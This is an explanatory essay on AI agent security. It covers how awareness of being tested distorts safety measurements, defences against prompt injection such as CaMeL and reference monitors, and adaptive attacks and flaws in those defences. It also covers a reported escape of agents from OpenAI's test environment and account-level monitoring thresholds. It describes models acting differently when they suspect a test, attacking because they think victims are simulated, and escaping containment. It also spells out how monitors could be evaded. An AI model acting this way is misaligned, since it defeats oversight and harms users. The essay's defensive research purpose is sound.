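Suppose two models both misbehave in 40 per cent of runs when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If one suspects a test in a quarter of runs and the other in three quarters, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 30 and 10 per cent. The second looks three times as safe, but if neither suspects a test in real use, both would misbehave 40 per cent of the time there.

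*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. A judge model scored this from the models' internal activity, so the figures include awareness that the models never put into words. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

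A rough calculation suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't explain the whole fall in harmful action. If Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and Mythos 5.1 suspected one in 35 per cent of runs and always behaved well in them, awareness alone would have cut the rate from 80 to 52 per cent. Anthropic measured about 30 per cent. The comparison is weak because the 35 per cent comes from different tests, and a simulated hacking exercise may arouse more suspicion than an ordinary audit.

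Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may become more careful, but one that concludes the victims are simulated may attack because nobody would be harmed. Souly and colleagues think some of Astra's attacks may have happened because it concluded the victims were simulated. In their test, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. If the increase is real, OpenAI's newer models became less restrained on this kind of task, while Anthropic's became more restrained.

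Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has identified the simulation. Mythos 5 also justified its actions by saying that nobody was real when its target was a real developer, so a model that correctly says this in a simulation hasn't shown that it would stop if somebody were real. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because running more simulations reduces the statistical error but doesn't show what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. Singh's theorem covers an extreme version of this problem, in which an adversary waits until testing ends. The measured rate can be misleading even if the model isn't hiding a plan, as long as it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

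## Controls outside the model and how they compare

An operating system can't tell which programs are malicious, so it limits what every program can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that developers do the same for AI agents by treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it, so that the limits hold whether a forbidden action comes from a planted instruction, a mistake or the model's own goals. The paper argues that training still helps, because a well-behaved model attempts fewer forbidden actions, but that security shouldn't depend on good behaviour. Developers still have to trust the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and the reference monitor that applies it.

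### A hostile email

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest message. An attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and written that message, giving their own address and also asking the assistant to forward the user's bank statements.

Under the principle of least privilege, a component gets only the permissions its task requires. The assistant needs to read the supplier's messages, open one contract and send one email. If it has no other permissions, it can't open the bank statements, even if the message has misled the model.

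Complete mediation means that every action goes through a check. A rule about email won't prevent data leaks if the assistant can also send data out through calendar invitations or shared files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but allowed one ordinary network command without approval. An attacker could plant instructions that made Claude Code leak secret keys through that command.

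The reference monitor performs the checks. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe how it works. Let s be the current state, including what the agent has read so far, and t the action it requests. The monitor pauses the action, works out the state that would follow,

s′ = Δ(s, t),

and applies the policy to s′. If the policy allows s′, the action runs. Otherwise the state stays at s, and the monitor tells the agent why, so that it can try another way. Giving a reason is less risky here than with a classifier, because rewording a request doesn't change what the action would do.

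These checks don't yet protect the contract. The user asked the assistant to send it to the address in the message, so the assistant has permission to do so. Information-flow control adds labels that stay with data as it moves. The contract carries the label "secret", and the address carries the label "untrusted" because it came from an outside message. Anything computed from two inputs carries the labels of both:

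label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y).

A policy can then require the user to confirm before secret data goes to an untrusted address. The monitor holds the email, which gives the user a chance to notice that the address is wrong.

Labels are hard to use when one language model reads everything. The model's output could depend on any of its inputs, so the system has to attach all their labels to that output. Soon every piece of data is labeled both secret and untrusted, and the policy blocks nearly everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this "label explosion" as an open problem.

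In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends a simpler rule that doesn't use labels. A model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the operator would let a stranger do. This would protect the contract, but would also stop the assistant from sending it to a genuine supplier.

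### How CaMeL keeps text from steering actions

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but only a quarantined model without tools reads outside text. In the example, the quarantined model would still pass on the attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the contract there.

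CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, fixes this weakness by adding information-flow control. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program, such as:

```
message  = latest_email(sender="supplier")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", message)
contract = get_file("contract")
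send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. The hostile message can change the value of `address`, but it can't add a line that forwards the bank statements, because the privileged model finished writing the program before any component opened the message. The interpreter also records that `address` came from an outside email and checks the policy before it sends anything. It could send the email immediately if the user already trusts the address and ask for approval otherwise, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

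CaMeL offers two kinds of protection. The first is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the agent to a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it can't create a new one. The second is control over where data goes, which depends on someone having written a suitable policy.

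Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite 67 per cent, which comes from the first version of the paper. CaMeL completed a much smaller share of tasks in two other tests. In a comparison reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that it completed 18 of 48 banking runs with its policy checks on, about half as many as with them off.

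Differences in set-up probably explain some of this gap. CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a tool's output before receiving that output, so it needs an exact description of its format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable results.

The policies themselves also account for some of the lost tasks. Some benchmark tasks tell the agent to do whatever an outside file says. No safe policy would permit that, so better engineering would not recover these tasks. In AgentDojo's Slack section, TypeGuard, a separate system that enforces similar policies, completed 15 of 21 tasks without the policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7.

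CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

### Adaptive attacks and newer designs

Most of these security results come from static attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revised each planted instruction over six rounds, knowing only whether it had worked. With GPT-4o mini as the agent and no defence, the attacks succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every static attack, let through 28.0 per cent of these attacks.

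CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Progent, which limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request, lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points and let through 7.7 per cent of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini. DRIFT, which also limits actions but relies partly on a language model's judgement, let through 2.6 per cent of static attacks and 6.4 per cent of adaptive ones. ROPE also performed well, but some of the same researchers developed it, so an independent test would be useful.

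Newer designs try to extend CaMeL's protection to more kinds of work. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates to others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL isn't enough, because the first agent may copy outside text into its request to the second, which treats the request as trusted. Their design sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

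The tests covered five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the new version. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the new version lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and about 0.9 points, so the losses may shrink as models get better at planning.

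Agents that operate a graphical interface are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out responses to many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo, and the system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

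The paper's headline result is that the design keeps up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. The protected agent completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt it completed 31, or 28 per cent. An attacker who controlled part of a web page, such as an advertisement, could mislead the model that reads the screen and make the agent follow an unwanted branch of its own plan. Extra checks by other models didn't reliably prevent this.

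Garby and colleagues built a system whose protection rests on a computer-checked proof. It shows that, unless the program deliberately marks outside data as trusted, the data can't affect trusted results. For any two sets of untrusted inputs u and u′,

P(trusted results | u) = P(trusted results | u′),

leaving aside differences in whether the program finishes. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had marked those contents as trusted in order to do its job. Without the power to do so, it blocked the attack but couldn't complete the genuine task either.

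In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper that describes this trade-off. The paper recommends designs that limit agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

### Where outside controls fall short

A reference monitor controls actions, so it offers little protection when the harm is in an answer. If a user asks for instructions to make a weapon, the only action is to show text to the person who requested it. CaMeL assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it isn't designed to stop this. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also doesn't check what the assistant tells the user. A summary of a hostile document could repeat the attacker's instruction, and the user might carry it out.

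Someone also has to write the policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. A good policy would let the agent open that issue, write in the comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text from outsiders. A model that writes the new policy from the whole conversation could include permissions an attacker wants. Clearing the conversation first is safer but loses what the agent has learned.

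*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a correct policy as one that allows exactly the same actions as the natural-language request in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can fully check whether a policy is correct, because the request is ambiguous. Current systems usually have a language model translate the request into a policy and don't validate the result, so the rules depend on a learned component.

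Ma and colleagues found that attacks work best when the user's request is vague. Their adaptive attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user specified the whole task and 54.2 per cent when the user left the choice of action to outside text. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request. Progent and DRIFT often did this by giving the agent read-only access, which prevented misuse but also stopped the agent from finishing the task.

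Some policies need a learned judgement, such as whether a message contains confidential information. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how a monitor can handle that uncertainty. Suppose an outgoing request draws on two messages, and a classifier gives them a 45 and a 25 per cent chance of being confidential. A monitor that judges each message separately, with a cut-off of 50 per cent, allows both. The chance that at least one is confidential is about 59 per cent if the two are independent and could be as high as

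0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70,

so a monitor that uses the worst case blocks the request. This prevents small risks from adding up unnoticed. But the method assumes that attackers can't affect how often the classifier is wrong, and adaptive attackers try to do exactly that.

Asking the user to settle doubtful cases helps only if the user pays attention. Willison warns that people who get many approval requests start agreeing to everything, and Claude Code's users approve nearly all requests.

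Finally, the controls are software and can have flaws. Garby and colleagues found two in CaMeL. The first is in how it tracks secrets. When a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't label that variable as secret. The second is that the code around the interpreter retries a program after a failure. Each retry can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it. Developers can fix both flaws, but the flaws show that a design with strong guarantees in theory can lack them in practice.

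### A containment failure and two objections

In July 2026, agents with reduced safeguards escaped OpenAI's test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the escape to a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but this service could make internet requests for them, so mediation was incomplete. Agents could also store data on the service, which let supposedly isolated runs communicate and broke the rules on information flow. The agents' access was meant for downloading packages, but it let them reach the wider internet, which was far more than the task required.

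One objection is that containment will fail against capable agents because they will find flaws in whatever confines them. The paper replies that the incident shows a poor implementation of sound principles. This diagnosis is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection. Complete mediation means that no unchecked route exists, so any escape through an unchecked route counts as a failure to implement it. Whether containment works against capable agents depends on how often developers can achieve complete mediation in large systems, and the paper acknowledges that this is difficult when containment relies on big, general-purpose services.

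Its stronger reply is that developers can improve explicit rules without weakening existing protections. If they remove a permission and the monitor works correctly, everything that was forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. Fable 5.1, for example, was more vulnerable to one-shot persuasion than Fable 5.

The opposite objection is that models will become robust enough to make outside controls unnecessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, which gives this objection some support. But they caution that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak. Stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

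The paper gives two reasons why a better model would not be enough on its own. Requests are often ambiguous, so even a careful model may misjudge what the user has authorised. Small changes in input can also change a model's behaviour, whereas a monitor applies the same rule to the same action every time. The paper acknowledges that the first reason applies to written policies too, because somebody has to interpret the request to write one.

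The paper also examines eleven published attacks on agents and finds a failure of information-flow control in all of them. This suggests that better controls would prevent many real attacks, but the researchers diagnosed the failures afterwards and didn't rebuild the products to try the attacks again.

### Controls on accounts

Account controls are the main protection outside the model against users who seek forbidden answers. They can limit who gets to try and how many attempts each person makes, but they can't judge an answer any better than a classifier can.

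Monitoring works by combining weak evidence across an account's requests. Anthropic's probe-based classifier flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary exchanges, so a typical customer would average one flag per 2,000 requests. If the company reviewed any account with ten flags in 1,000 requests, and flags were independent, a typical customer would have less than a one in a billion chance of reaching that threshold. The automated search that defeated Anthropic's earlier classifiers used about 660,000 queries. If the system flagged half of them, an attacker would need about 37,000 accounts to stay below ten flags on each.

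The same rule would be unfair to some customers. A chemist whose harmless requests are flagged 2 per cent of the time would expect 20 flags in 1,000 requests and would almost certainly face a review. Identity checks can help, because a company can apply different limits to people whose work it has verified. They also make it harder to get a new account after a ban.

These controls work best against people who need many attempts on a hosted model and can't easily replace their accounts. They do much less against someone who has stolen a company's account, already has a working jailbreak, or prepares the attack on another model. They have no effect on attackers without an account, such as someone running an open-weight model or planting instructions on a web page.

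To defend against planted instructions, the organisation that runs the agent can watch for failed or unusual actions. David C recommends this because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. A developer can watch its own agents in the same way, but it also needs to compare runs, because in the OpenAI incident, agents in separate runs shared what they had learned.

### What each kind of protection adds

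| Problem | Learned safeguards | Controls outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A user seeks harmful information | Provide most of the protection, because they can judge what a request or answer means | Limit attempts and restrict access, but only on hosted models |
| Outside text contains planted instructions | Lower the chance that the model follows them, including in tasks too vague for a precise policy | Can rule out forbidden actions however the text is worded, at some cost in completed tasks |
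| The model takes harmful steps of its own | Make such steps less likely and can flag some before they happen | Limit what any step can reach, if the controls cover every route |

For agents, the two kinds of protection also tend to fail for different reasons. Wording that misleads a model doesn't give it permission to open a file, and a gap in a network rule does no harm if the model never uses it. The two are more likely to fail together when the user tells the agent to follow an outside document, because the model then has a reason to follow an attacker's text in that document, and the policy may have to allow the resulting actions.

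In the NCSC post, David C takes a position close to that of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Databases can defend against SQL injection, an older attack that disguises commands as data, because they can process the two separately. A language model doesn't separate them and only predicts the next token. He therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can always trick into misusing its authority. He recommends restricting the system's actions with controls that don't rely on a language model, and using training and the marking of untrusted text to lower the risk. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says that language models may be unsuitable where an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

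Developers use both approaches, but the emphasis depends on the problem. Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers and account monitoring to stop Fable 5 from giving dangerous help. For Claude Code, it treats isolation and network controls as the real security boundary, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the operating-system sandbox is optional, so users may run the agent without it. OpenAI's standard set-up for agents sharply reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems, but that set-up includes a system prompt, which works only if the model follows it.
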